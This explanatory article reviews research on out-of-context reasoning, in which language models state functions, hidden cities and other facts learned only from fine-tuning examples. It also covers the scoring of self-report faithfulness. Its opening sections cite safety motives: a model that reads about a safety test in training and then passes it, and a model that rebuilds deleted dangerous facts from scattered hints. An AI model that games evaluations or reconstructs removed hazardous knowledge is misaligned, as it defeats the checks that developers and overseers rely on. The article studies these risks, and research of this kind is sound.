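# Can language models state functions and facts they learned only from examples?

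## How the experiments work and what counts as success

Language models store what they learn in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can simply read a rule or a fact off them. But a model can sometimes put into words a rule that it met only through examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further training on short snippets of Python code. A typical snippet imported a function under a meaningless name and printed its value at one input, such as 6 for input 19. No snippet contained a definition. The researchers then asked the model, in a fresh conversation, what the function computes. The right answer in this example is ⌊x/3⌋, "divide by three and round down". The model could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions in the experiment.

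How reliably a model's answer reflects what it learned matters for two reasons. First, if the answer is reliable, people could find out what a network has learned by asking it before they use it. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) present self-explanation as another way to understand networks whose neurons and circuits remain hard to interpret. Second, a developer may delete dangerous facts, such as how to make pathogens, from a model's training text. Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could rebuild a deleted fact from hints scattered across the remaining documents.

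### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a new, usually small, dataset, which changes its weights permanently. Some experiments instead train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original model stays fixed. Others compare the effect of fine-tuning with that of a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. In in-context learning, the examples appear in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. For example, a user might give ten input–output pairs, and the model continues the pattern with an eleventh. This doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps nothing of the pattern after the conversation ends.

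Out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion when the supporting evidence or reasoning steps are not in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer by a researcher who also worked on the function experiment, illustrates the deductive kind by asking which writer won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model must answer immediately. To answer correctly, it has to combine her birth year, 1989, with that year's laureate, Camilo José Cela, and neither fact is in the prompt. If the model can write out its steps first (chain of thought), the reasoning is in the context, and the same answer no longer counts as out-of-context reasoning.

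Current models do this with moderate success. Ryan Greenblatt, in a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. Facts from fine-tuning are harder to combine. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found that models failed when both facts were invented and came from separate fine-tuning documents, but could succeed when one was a natural fact from pretraining.

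In inductive out-of-context reasoning, a model infers a hidden value from many training examples, none of which states it, and uses it later with none of those examples in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and a place they called "City 50337". One document gave the distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. No single distance identifies the city, but together they point to Paris. The test is whether the model can say that City 50337 is Paris.

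Evans suggests that in some inductive cases, part of the reasoning happens during training rather than in written steps, as the model finds a compact way to store the data. He also says that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model is reasoning or repeating something it memorised, so they look for questions whose answers are unlikely to appear anywhere in the pretraining text. They often use codenames, which are meaningless labels such as "City 50337" or a random six-letter string, because no web page explains what the label stands for in the experiment.

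### From description to behaviour, and the reverse

Evans traces the term "out-of-context" to work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, and the first definition of out-of-context reasoning to *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023). Berglund's group worried that a model might read about a safety test during training and later pass it without having seen an example of it. To study a harmless version, they fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, answers in German, but the training text contained no German answers from it. The test prompt named Pangolin and included an ordinary question in English, and the model scored a point if it replied in German.

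Training GPT-3 on 300 copies of each chatbot's description did not work. It scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in their grading. The score rose to 17% when they trained on hundreds of ChatGPT rewordings of each description ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"). In a harder version, some documents linked the chatbot Pangolin to an invented company, others linked Pangolin to German, and the prompt mentioned only the company. The best model scored 9%. Even the smallest models learned to recite a chatbot's description in response to an unfamiliar prompt, but acting on the description was much harder.

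The information could still make a large difference. In a separate experiment, Berglund and colleagues rewarded a small model for writing positive film reviews and, far more heavily, for writing in German. After 500 training steps, the version trained on text about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time. A version whose training text left out Pangolin never learned to earn the larger reward.

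The experiments on functions and cities reverse this, training the model on examples of behaviour and then asking it for the description. Treutlein and colleagues also presented every training example in many phrasings or code layouts, but they never trained the model directly on the fact they later asked about.

### The formal set-up

Treutlein and colleagues write *z* for the latent, the hidden function, fact or rule that generates the training examples and that no example states. Two procedures depend on it. One, φ_T, produces training documents; the other, φ_E, produces test questions:

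D = {d₁, …, dₙ} ~ φ_T(z)  Q ~ φ_E(z)

In the first example, *z* is the function x ↦ ⌊x/3⌋. The procedure φ_T draws a whole number between −99 and 98 and generates a code snippet that prints the function's value at that number. φ_E generates questions such as "What function does this compute?", requests for an input that would give a certain output, and multiple-choice questions about the function's definition.

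The questions in Q must differ in form from the documents in D, and a model must be unable to do well on them unless it has learned *z* from D. Answering them also requires what the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on number pairs does not teach a model how to write a Python definition, and a list of distances contains nothing about French food, which the researchers also asked about. When a question asks directly for the latent, the following sections call the answer a self-report, meaning a model's own statement, in words, code or a multiple-choice answer, of what it learned. Treutlein and colleagues never fine-tuned on such direct questions, so the model had no practice at giving a definition after a codename.

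The test prompt may not contain any training examples. If it contained 19 → 6 and 30 → 10, a capable model could work out the function from the prompt, and its answer would not be evidence of what it had learned from fine-tuning. The experiments also ban chain of thought, because a model that could write freely might recite a few memorised pairs and reason from those.

The model might still be recalling training pairs and silently inferring the rule when asked, rather than during fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on three. They argue that a model that cannot infer the latent from examples in its prompt is unlikely to infer it from remembered ones, so the inference probably happened during fine-tuning. This argument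 is reasonable for the cities, but weaker for the functions, where the model did beat chance from examples in the prompt. It is weaker still for stronger models, because GPT-4 learned better from the prompt than GPT-3.5 on all tasks in preliminary trials.

### Three measurements that can come apart

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on an invented function with the codename *tavoke*, whose hidden rule is "double the input and subtract 1", so 4 gives 7 and 10 gives 19. The model gets 198 of 200 inputs right that were not in the training data. Its task accuracy, which measures how well it does the task it was trained on, is therefore 99%. When the researcher asks for the rule, the model answers "it adds 3 to the input", which is true only for the input 4. This self-report is wrong, even though something in the weights computes the right outputs. This can happen because fine-tuning adjusted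 the weights to produce the right outputs without ever testing the model's description of the rule.

A model can just as easily describe a function correctly without having learned it. If the hidden rule is "add 1" and training fails completely, the model's outputs will be no better than before. Asked what *tavoke* does, the model may still answer "it adds 1" because such functions are common in example code, so the correct answer is not evidence that it learned the rule.

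A self-report is correct, in this sense, if it matches the latent that the experimenter chose, and faithful if it matches what the model does. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide enough range of new examples, including examples unlike those in training. A correct self-report from a model with high task accuracy is usually faithful too. An exception would arise if the training data for *tavoke* held only positive numbers and the model ignored minus signs. If the model reported "double the input and subtract 1", the report would match the latent but imply an output of −9 for the input −4, when the model outputs 7. The report "drop the sign, double, subtract 1" would describe the model better, but a grader who looked only at the latent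 would mark it wrong. Sherburn and colleagues therefore accept a rule other than the intended one if it fits the model's behaviour.

Unusual inputs matter because they can distinguish rules that agree on ordinary inputs. Sherburn and colleagues test rules for sorting strings of words, mostly with the examples in the prompt. A rule such as "contains the word 'dog'" is ambiguous until someone tries "DOG". Even perfect agreement on such inputs does not prove that the model uses the rule it states. A model that states "contains 'lizard'" could be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that no test includes. Behavioural tests can refute a model's self-report, but can support it only for the inputs tested. Sherburn and colleagues therefore treat a correct statement of the rule as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

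Faithfulness also admits of a number. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make it easier to predict the model's answers to similar questions. They show a second model one of the first model's answers and ask it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

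NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the observer predicts 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. A score of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative score means it made the observer's predictions less accurate.

Across 18 models the scores ran from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative but left most of the prediction errors uncorrected. Depending on the model, about 5–15% of explanations misled all five observer models into wrong predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues asked unmodified models to explain single decisions, which differs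 from asking a fine-tuned model to state a rule it has learned. Such a rule can still be judged by how well it predicts the model's behavior, and this test is very strict for a function, because a stated definition predicts the output for every input.

### Guarding against lucky answers

The "adds 1" case shows why a raw count of correct self-reports can mislead. Comparing that count with the model's score before fine-tuning doesn't fully solve the problem, because, as Treutlein and colleagues point out, a model that hasn't been fine-tuned often refuses to say what a function with a nonsense name does. Its score is then close to zero, so almost any score after fine-tuning looks like progress.

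For most of their questions they use a harder comparison, the shuffled-name baseline. Each of their models learned 19 functions at once, under 19 codenames. To score the function x + 14, they ask about its codename and record how often the model answers "x + 14". The baseline is how often the model gives that same answer when asked about randomly chosen other names. If a model tends to answer "x + 14" whatever the name, its score and baseline will be about equal. If it gives the definition 40% of the time for the right name and 2% of the time for other names, it has linked the function to its name.

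The baseline for blind guessing is at most 1/19, or about 5%. Let p(d | c) be the probability that the model gives definition *d* when asked about codename *c*. If every answer is one of the 19 valid definitions, these probabilities add up to 1 for each codename, so their average over all 19 × 19 pairings of names and definitions is 19/361 = 1/19. If the model sometimes gives an irrelevant answer, the probabilities add up to less than 1, which lowers the baseline and makes it easier to beat.

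Shuffling needs several latents of the same type, but some experiments have only one, such as a single game or a single lookup procedure. These experiments can instead use the prior-guess rate, which is how often the model states the correct rule before any training on it. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, researchers fine-tuned models on a task in which the hidden step was to look up two numbers in a table and add them. Afterwards the models stated the rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time. This looked like success until the researchers found that the models had guessed the rule at a similar rate before any training, because adding is the obvious thing to do with two numbers.

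The untrained model is a fair comparison in a multiple-choice test, since it will usually pick a letter even when it would decline to write a definition. Treutlein and colleagues use this comparison for the cities, because a model may lean towards Paris in any list of options merely because Paris is famous. Some latents need the comparison less. For example, a later run included the function x + 883, which a model is unlikely to guess by chance.

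## Arithmetic functions learned from input–output pairs

The function x + 883 comes from the part of *Connecting the Dots* that most directly tests whether a model can describe a relation it learned from examples. A function has an exact definition, so a computer can check the model's answer by running it, and no grader has to judge a vague description. The 2024 experiment used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so its scores are a poor estimate of what current models can do. They are still useful because they show the same model describing one function well and a very similar one hardly at all.

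### Nineteen functions under six-letter names

The 19 functions that each model learned together all take a whole number as input.

| Training | Functions |
|---|---|
| Single outputs only (11) | x, x + 5, x − 1, −x, 3x, ⌊x/3⌋, x mod 2, "x ≥ 3", "x is even", 1.5x, 1.75x |
| Single outputs and combinations (8) | x + 14, x − 11, 4x, ⌊x/4⌋, x mod 3, 3x + 2, −5x + 3, max(x, −2) |

Here x mod 2 is the remainder after dividing x by 2, max(x, −2) is the larger of x and −2, and the two functions in quotation marks return True or False.

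Each function had a codename of six random lowercase letters. The researchers kept only names that GPT-3.5 splits into three tokens (chunks of text), so that no name would be easier for the model to process than another. They fine-tuned ten models, each with new names and training data, so that a name that happened to help in one run would not affect the others.

A training example is a short Python file, and the model learns to produce the file's output:

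```
from functions import kwoats, adarnq

out = kwoats(-75)
print(out)
```

The correct output is −19, which fits ⌊x/4⌋, since −75/4 is −18.75 and rounds down to −19. This file doesn't use the second name, `adarnq`. Most files import two names, so the model has to learn which one the code calls. Some files store the input or the output in a variable first, and others print the result directly. Every conversation began with an instruction that the model was a "superintelligent python interpreter" and should reply with the exact output of the code.

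Each model trained once through 96,000 examples. About half of these were files like the one above, with a single function and a single input. Inputs ran from −99 to 98, which makes 198 possible values, so the average number of examples for each function and input is

48,000 / (19 × 198) = 48,000 / 3,762 ≈ 12.8

Treutlein and colleagues give this figure as "around 13". With random draws, the chance that a particular function and input never appear together in training is about three in a million. A model could therefore score perfectly on inputs from this range by memorising 198 answers per name, without learning any rule. Accuracy on inputs outside the range matters more for this reason, and the researchers also tested numbers down to −199 and up to 199.

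The other 48,000 examples used only the eight functions in the second row of the table. Some added a whole number to a function's output or subtracted a whole number from it, some added or subtracted the outputs of two functions, and the rest fed the output of one function into another. If the three types were equally common, as the sampling scheme implies, each of the eight functions was called about 10,000 times in these examples, in addition to the 2,500 or so single-output examples for every function. The eight thus appeared about five times as often as the other eleven.

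### What the researchers asked

The most demanding question was "What function does gtipfi compute?" The model had to reply with only a lambda expression, Python's one-line form of a function definition. The researchers ran this code on a range of inputs and compared its outputs with the true ones. A definition written in an unexpected way, such as `n + n + n` for 3x, can pass this check.

Three multiple-choice questions gave the model a codename and five options, which were Python definitions, English descriptions such as "Adds 14 to the input", or types of function such as addition or comparison. Another gave a definition, such as x + 5, and the model had to pick the right codename from five. A further question asked whether a function returns a whole number, a decimal or a True/False value.

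The remaining questions required the model to use a function in a new way, without describing it. In function inversion, the model had to supply an input that produces a given output. If `qwyxbb` returns −76 and the hidden rule is x − 1, the answer is −75. In the combination questions, the model had to predict the output of code that called two functions, either one after the other or with their results added or subtracted. Both kinds of question test whether the model has learned a function even when it fails to describe it.

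Treutlein and colleagues report the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the ten models. Their summary gives four of these averages, with the shuffled-name baseline or its equivalent:

| Question | Correct | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the definition in code | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Pick the English description from five | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Give an input for a stated output | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Compose two functions | 0.23 | 0.08 |

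All four beat the baseline by a wide margin, so fine-tuning did link the names to the right functions. But a written definition was more likely to be wrong than right. The rise from 0.43 to 0.74 when the model only had to recognise the description may partly reflect easy wrong options, which were drawn at random from the other 18 functions. When the right answer is "Adds 5 to the input", the only other function in the list that adds a constant is x + 14, and it is among the four wrong options only 22% of the time (4/18). In the other 78% of cases, a model can choose correctly if it knows only that the function adds something, whereas a written definition also has to give the right number.

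### Which functions the model could state

The models defined most of the simple functions correctly but had trouble with the affine functions 3x + 2 and −5x + 3, which multiply the input and then add a constant. Too little training probably isn't the reason, because both were among the eight functions that got about five times as much training as the others. The difficulty may be that an affine definition has two constants and both must be right for the answer to count, but the experiment didn't test this.

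The models wrote a correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. This is the most puzzling result, because the two functions look equally easy. The chart in the paper's main text covers 14 of the 19 functions and omits both of these, so readers have to go to the appendix to see the clearest failure.

The wrong answers for x + 5 were often x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. A reader who didn't know what the codename stood for could learn from such an answer that the function adds a small number. But the answer can't be used to predict exact outputs, because it is wrong for every input. For example, x + 2 turns 10 into 12, while the model itself, if it has learned the task, gives 15.

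### Describing the function and computing it

The researchers reported that the models were much more reliable at predicting outputs than at putting the functions into words. After the paper came out, a reader asked whether a model's stated definition matched its own predictions, and one of the researchers did an informal check. For each model and function, the check compared accuracy on inputs outside the training range with the probability of a correct written definition. The correlation was about 0.16, which means that one accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The correlation may be low partly because accuracy varied little, as it would if nearly all the functions had high accuracy. Even so, a model's accuracy on a function was a poor guide to whether its definition would be right.

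The researcher then examined one fine-tuned model and the function 1.75x. The model did well on inputs within the training range and got 82% right outside it, with the errors mostly on inputs below −100. Asked for the definition, it gave x × 3.5 several times, and also x × 2, x × 2.8, x × 1.5 and x × 15.72. None of the definitions in the published sample was x × 1.75. The model's predictions agreed much better with the true function than with any of the definitions it gave. This is a real instance of the *tavoke* case from the previous section, in which a model does the task accurately but its self-report describes neither the hidden function nor its own behaviour. The researcher chose this function and model because the accuracy outside the range was imperfect, so this single case shows that the mismatch happens but not how often.

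The researcher's impression was that wrong outputs at the edge of the range looked more like noise or slips in calculation than like consistent use of another multiplier. If that is right, the model described the function as 3.5x but did not compute 3.5x anywhere.

### Why x − 1 and not x + 5?

Treutlein and colleagues list three candidate explanations and don't choose between them. The first is that the model can tell that x + 5 adds a small constant but has difficulty stating the exact constant. They don't know why this would happen for x + 5 and not for x − 1, but mention the model's earlier training data, the way it splits numbers into tokens, and biases from the other functions in the same run as possible reasons. The second is that certain codenames, such as those beginning with "py", may have pushed the model towards misreading the question. It sometimes answered with text like `<function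 pyalvt at 0x1055e2588>`, which is what Python prints when it displays a function without calling it. The third is noise, since a different set of fine-tuning runs might have given different results for individual functions.

Of these explanations for the gap, the codenames seem the least likely. Each run used new names, so x + 5 would have had to get bad names repeatedly while x − 1 mostly did not. Noise would also have had to favor x − 1 repeatedly, though with only ten runs, some of the gap could be chance. Biases from the other functions fit the pattern better, because every run used the same 19 functions and any interference between them would recur. Testing this would require runs with a different set of functions, which the researchers did in one experiment for another purpose.

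Their worry was that the functions were too familiar. GPT-3.5 had probably met x + 14 or 3x many times in pretraining, complete with examples of inputs and outputs, and might only be matching a pattern it already knew. So they repeated the experiment with 20 functions that all add or subtract a constant, most of them far less common, from x − 851 to x + 883. They also widened the inputs to between −1,999 and 1,998. With the same number of examples, this gives

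48,000 / (20 × 3,998) ≈ 0.6

single-output examples for each function and input, instead of 13. More than half of all the pairs never appeared in training, so memorising outputs could not get a model far, and even the test on inputs from the training range became a test of the rule.

The models did well here too, writing correct definitions and inverting functions even for constants as large as 883, which luck cannot explain. A general inability to put exact constants into words therefore does not explain the x + 5 failure. But every function in this run had the same form, so a model had to find only one number per name. Also, x + 883 was one of 14 functions in this run that appeared in combinations during training. In the first run, the model had to work out the function's form as well as its constant, and small constants have many plausible neighbours, since x + 1 and x + 2 are common in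 code. That would explain why the models got 883 right and 5 wrong, but this is a guess that Treutlein and colleagues did not test.

### Running a function backwards

During training, the models only saw a codename and an input followed by an output. Function inversion requires them to give the input instead, and there was good reason to expect them to fail. Several groups of researchers found in 2023 that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot use them in the form "B is A". For example, a model that learns from fine-tuning that the mayor of an invented town called Tarn is Olga Petrie can answer when asked who the mayor of Tarn is. But when asked which town Olga Petrie is mayor of, it may do no better than a model that never saw the fact. Evans counts this failure, called the reversal curse, among the fundamental limitations of out-of-context reasoning in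 autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time from left to right.

The fine-tuned models nevertheless gave a valid input 60% of the time, against a baseline of 11%. Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why the curse doesn't apply. First, the functions are simple rules, whereas the link between Tarn and Olga Petrie is arbitrary, so a model can't work out one from the other. Second, GPT-3.5 had already learned in pretraining how to invert ordinary functions. Once the model associates `qwyxbb` with subtracting 1, it needs only simple arithmetic to find the input that gives −76.

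If this is correct, inversion gives some evidence about what the weights contain. A model that had only memorised 198 outputs for each name would hold 198 arbitrary links from input to output, and the reversal curse should stop it from using them in reverse. Correct inversions therefore suggest that the model had learned something closer to the rule. The argument is weaker for some functions, because the researchers accepted any input that gives the stated output. If x mod 2 equals 1, for example, any odd number is correct, and about half of all whole numbers are odd. Such functions probably account for much of the 11% baseline.

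The question that gives a definition and asks for the codename also reverses the training order, and neither of the two reasons helps much here. No pretraining knowledge connects x + 5 with a string such as `jpjszd`. The models still answered correctly more often than the baseline, possibly because multiple choice lets a model avoid the reversal. All five names are in the prompt, so the model can recall what each one does, in the usual direction, and pick the match. A version that listed no names would test whether the models can go from the function to the name unaided.

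The model inverted functions more often than it defined them (0.60 against 0.43). Subtracting the baselines narrows the difference to 0.49 against 0.40. It is hard to conclude much from this difference, because a definition must be right for every input while an inversion needs only one number. The difference is, however, consistent with the 1.75x case, where the model could use a function that it could not name.

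### Combining two functions

To predict the output of code that feeds one function into another, a model must compute an intermediate value and use it without writing it out. One training file passes 5 to `klmyfm`, passes the result to `ckhtts` and prints 8. This output and one from another example fit x mod 3 for `klmyfm` and 4x for `ckhtts`. In this file, 5 mod 3 is 2, and 4 × 2 is 8. The researchers made the test easier by using only inputs from −15 to 14, which keeps the intermediate values small, and by leaving out functions that return True or False.

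This is the only place in the paper where the researchers trained the models on the kind of question they later asked, because the models could not otherwise answer such questions. For the eight functions that appeared in combinations during training, good results show only that the model learned that task and can handle new instances of it. The informative cases are the functions that the model had seen only on their own. Even for these, the model had practised the question format with other functions, so the evidence is weaker than for written definitions, which the model never practised.

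On these functions the models beat the baseline by 6 percentage points for composition and 20 for adding and subtracting outputs. Treutlein and colleagues describe this as a weak but statistically significant ability to combine what the models had learned. The summary figures for composition, 0.23 against a baseline of 0.08, imply a gap of 15 points rather than 6. Both gaps are small, and the paper does not explain the difference between them, though they may average over different functions.

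A model may score low on composition because it does not know one of the functions well enough, or because it knows both but fails to carry out two steps without writing anything down. The experiment cannot separate these causes, so a failure to compose functions is poor evidence that a model's correct definition of one was a fluke. Models given examples in the prompt did better on composition than the fine-tuned ones, although they did worse overall.

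### Two functions and no name

All of these questions use a codename, which may help the model a lot. The codename gives the model a fixed name to associate with what it learns, and its presence in the prompt signals that there is something to learn about. Outside experiments, patterns in training data rarely come with labels, so Treutlein and colleagues designed a second task, Mixture of Functions, in which no function has a name.

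The researchers fine-tuned each GPT-3.5 model on two hidden functions from a list of five: x + 5, 3x, ⌊x/2⌋, x mod 2 and x − 1. They trained two models for each of the ten possible pairs, 20 in all. A training example began with a general request such as "Compute the output for the given input", then gave three inputs with their outputs. One of the two functions, chosen at random for each example, produced all three outputs. If the pair was x − 1 and 3x, one example might turn 76 into 75, 45 into 44 and −19 into −20, while the next tripled its inputs. Nothing in the examples indicated that there were two functions, or even a fixed set of functions. With 6,000 examples, the model saw each combination of function and input about 45 times.

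Doing this well takes a particular kind of skill. For the first input of an example, the model can't know which function applies, so the best it can do is give each of the two possible outputs half of the probability. For 76 these are 75 and 228. After seeing the first answer it can tell which function is in play, and the other two outputs follow. The researchers scored the first output by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities *p* and the correct ones *q*:

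TVD = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *y*. The score is 1 minus this distance. If a model gave 75 a probability of 0.6 and 228 a probability of 0.4, the distance would be ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 and the score 0.9. The shortcut the researchers used to estimate this from samples is harsher on lopsided guesses like that one, and would give 0.8. So their finding that the models learned the task almost perfectly doesn't come from a lenient score.

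The models were much worse at reporting the functions than at computing them. The researchers showed the model a prompt in the usual layout, with three inputs and the word "redacted" in place of each output. They then asked which functions the researchers could have chosen, with all five as options, and counted an answer only if it named exactly the two right functions. The baseline for a model that always picks exactly two functions is 1/10, because there are ten possible pairs. The models beat the baseline, but their scores were so low that the chart's scale stops at 15%. At around 15%, a model with almost perfect task accuracy would be wrong about five times out of six when asked which functions it had been computing.

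Other questions did not ask for the functions themselves. Given the input 19 with the output hidden, the models gave the largest or smallest possible output correctly more often than the baseline, GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. For the pair x + 5 and x − 1, the largest is 24. The models also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were. The baseline chose the right option about 20% of the time, as a random guess among five would. The models' result on this question is the weakest of the set because the right answer was always two, so their score would also have risen if fine-tuning had made them more likely to answer "2" for some unrelated reason.

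The experiment shows that a model can report something about a hidden structure that has no name, which was the researchers' main question. It is harder to say how much a name helps. The scores are far below those for named functions, but the tasks also differed in several other ways. The model had to identify two functions at once and got no credit for identifying only one. Its training examples also let it infer the function from the first answer, so it had less need to store the pair in its weights. A fair comparison would give a codename to the same pairs in the same format, but the paper doesn't include this test.

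The models also had something like a label to work with, since a distinctive prompt layout can serve as a cue much as a codename does. The redacted prompt improved the results, and the researchers acknowledge that the models probably tied what they had learned to the particular format of the prompts. To guard against this, they marked the numbers with "x =" and "y =" in half of the training examples and showed bare numbers in the other half. They could then ask questions without the markers, in case the model had come to store information about the functions there. Learning of this kind could be even harder from ordinary pretraining text, which has no special dataset or recurring layout, although Treutlein and colleagues point out that more varied data might also help.

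### What later work has tested

The researchers didn't run the 19-function experiment on GPT-4 because fine-tuning it was too expensive, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the unnamed mixtures. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to the model's weights or the details of the training procedure, so the researchers couldn't check what happened inside the model when it described one function correctly and another wrongly. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), by Atticus Wang and colleagues, investigates this question in Google's Gemma, whose weights are public.

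Replications of the function task on recent frontier models are harder to find. The March 2026 edition of Evans's reading list still gives the 2024 paper as the only reference for learning functions inductively, and the newer work under the same heading is mostly about other kinds of hidden structure, such as a preference for risk. Someone may have repeated the experiment without appearing on the list. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5 at reasoning without written steps, so a current model might well state 3x + 2 or x + 5 without trouble. But better arithmetic alone wouldn't establish that its definitions follow its task accuracy more closely than a correlation of 0.16.

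## Facts pieced together from scattered clues: a city, coins and Boolean variables

The remaining three tasks in *Connecting the Dots* replace arithmetic with other hidden information: which real city a code stands for, how biased a coin is, and whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1. They also show more clearly how strongly pretraining pulls a model towards familiar answers, which the function experiments left uncertain.

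### A city known only by distances and directions

Each fine-tuned model learned five codes at once, for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. About half of the training questions were about the distance between a coded city and a known one. The others were about compass direction, such as where City 50337 lies relative to Kinshasa (to the north).

For each code, the researchers chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, because a short distance, such as 20 km from Versailles, would reveal that the coded city was Paris. They asked two kinds of question about each known city, each in five phrasings, which made 500 × 2 × 5 = 5,000 examples per code. Another 45 examples per code compared the coded cities with one another, for a total of 5,045 per code and 25,225 in all. The researchers added random noise of up to 200 km to each distance, converted about half of the distances to miles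 and rounded them to the nearest hundred, so that the model could not match a figure it had memorised in pretraining.

Despite this noise, a program that solved the geometry could locate City 50337 almost exactly. Each distance puts it on a blurred circle around a known city, and three such circles narrow it down to a region. With 500 distances, the noise mostly averages out. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of about 120 km, the remaining uncertainty is roughly 120 × √(2/500) ≈ 8 km in each direction.

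Every prompt, in training and in testing, began with the same introduction, which said that the model was an assistant at a GPS company that gives cities unique codes, that it had access to the database of codes and real names, and that its job was to answer truthfully. The introduction names no city, but it helps a good deal, because the model doesn't have to discover that City 50337 is a real place and has a reason to answer instead of objecting that it has never heard of the city. If a developer deleted a fact from ordinary pretraining text, no remaining document would state that the fact exists and that the model should know it.

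The ten GPT-3.5 models, each trained with its own set of codes, got the compass directions right every time. For distances to far-away cities that were not in the training data, the models' median errors averaged 283 km. Errors were larger for cities nearer than 2,000 km, probably because the models had trouble giving distances unlike any they had trained on. This complicates tests of faithfulness that include unusual inputs. For example, a model might correctly name Paris but say that Brussels, which is about 260 km from Paris, is 2,000 km away. Its self-report would be correct but wouldn't predict its own answers.

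When the researchers asked which city a code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time, excluding refusals. They could also pick the right city from five options, even from a list such as Paris, Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice. For the country question, if the options were France and its nearest neighbours, a model without any fine-tuning could often find the answer because it tended to choose the country in the middle of the group. So the researchers centred the list on a different country. For Paris, they used the countries closest to Belgium, which include France.

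The food question adds a step. The options for Paris included beef Wellington, boeuf bourguignon, a Dutch cheese snack, Luxembourg potato fritters and a German butter cake. The model has to get from the code to France and then from France to the dish without writing anything down, much as in Evans's question about the Nobel Prize and Taylor Swift's birth year. The models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random guess. The researchers kept only dishes that GPT-3.5 could already match to their country, so the errors probably come from uncertainty about the place rather than the food.

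Other models and training methods don't always reproduce this result. When Wang and colleagues tried the task on Google's Gemma 3 for *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, a LoRA adapter on every layer gave the model almost no ability to answer questions about the hidden city. An adapter on a single layer worked better, with some success for Tokyo when it was placed on one of layers 14 to 16. They suspect that a single-layer adapter does better because it avoids overfitting, or fitting the particular training examples at the expense of the pattern behind them.

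### Why Ankara came out as Istanbul

The researchers chose five very famous cities because they found that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models mistook Ankara for Istanbul when Ankara was the hidden city, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They think pretraining leaves the model with a strong bias towards well-known cities. Distance alone doesn't explain the mistake, since the models could tell London from Paris, and both pairs of cities are about 350 km apart. The models also had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France.

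This is easier to see with odds. The odds of answering Ankara and not Istanbul depend on how strongly the evidence favours Ankara, multiplied by how readily the model would have said Ankara without any evidence:

final odds = strength of the evidence × prior odds

If a model is 20 times more likely to say Istanbul than Ankara before training, and the distances it has absorbed favour Ankara by 5 to 1, it will still favour Istanbul by 4 to 1. Hundreds of distances would give a perfect reasoner enough evidence to make that initial preference irrelevant, but the models evidently absorbed only a small part of that evidence.

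Confusing Ankara with Istanbul adds little error on the training task. A far-away city's distances to the two differ by at most 350 km, and typically by about 250 km if the known cities lie in all directions. This typical difference is less than the GPT-3.5 models' average error of 283 km. A model that treated Ankara as Istanbul throughout could therefore look quite competent at the task, and "Istanbul" would be a faithful self-report because it would describe the model's behaviour well. If the model's distances fitted Ankara, the self-report would be wrong about both the data and the model. The researchers don't say which happened.

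The Ankara case also limits what the 56% shows. The shuffled-name baseline catches a model that answers "Paris" for every code, but it can't correct for the choice of cities, and the researchers chose cities that the models were already inclined to name. A random sample of the world's cities would presumably give a much lower score. An answer of "Istanbul" is better read as "somewhere near Istanbul". An obscure name would be better evidence than a famous one, because the model would have had to overcome its bias toward famous cities to give it. The facts that a developer might want to delete from training text are seldom the most familiar answer, so the same bias could make them harder for a model to rebuild.

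### Coins that come up heads 70% or 80% of the time

In the coin task, models must infer each coin's probability of landing heads. Four coins called KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM appear as objects in Python code. Two are fair, one favours heads, and one favours tails by the same amount. The biased coins land on their favoured side with probability 0.7 for half of the models and 0.8 for the other half. Each training example contains the result of one flip, which the code prints either directly or in another form, such as "success" if the flip matches a bet.

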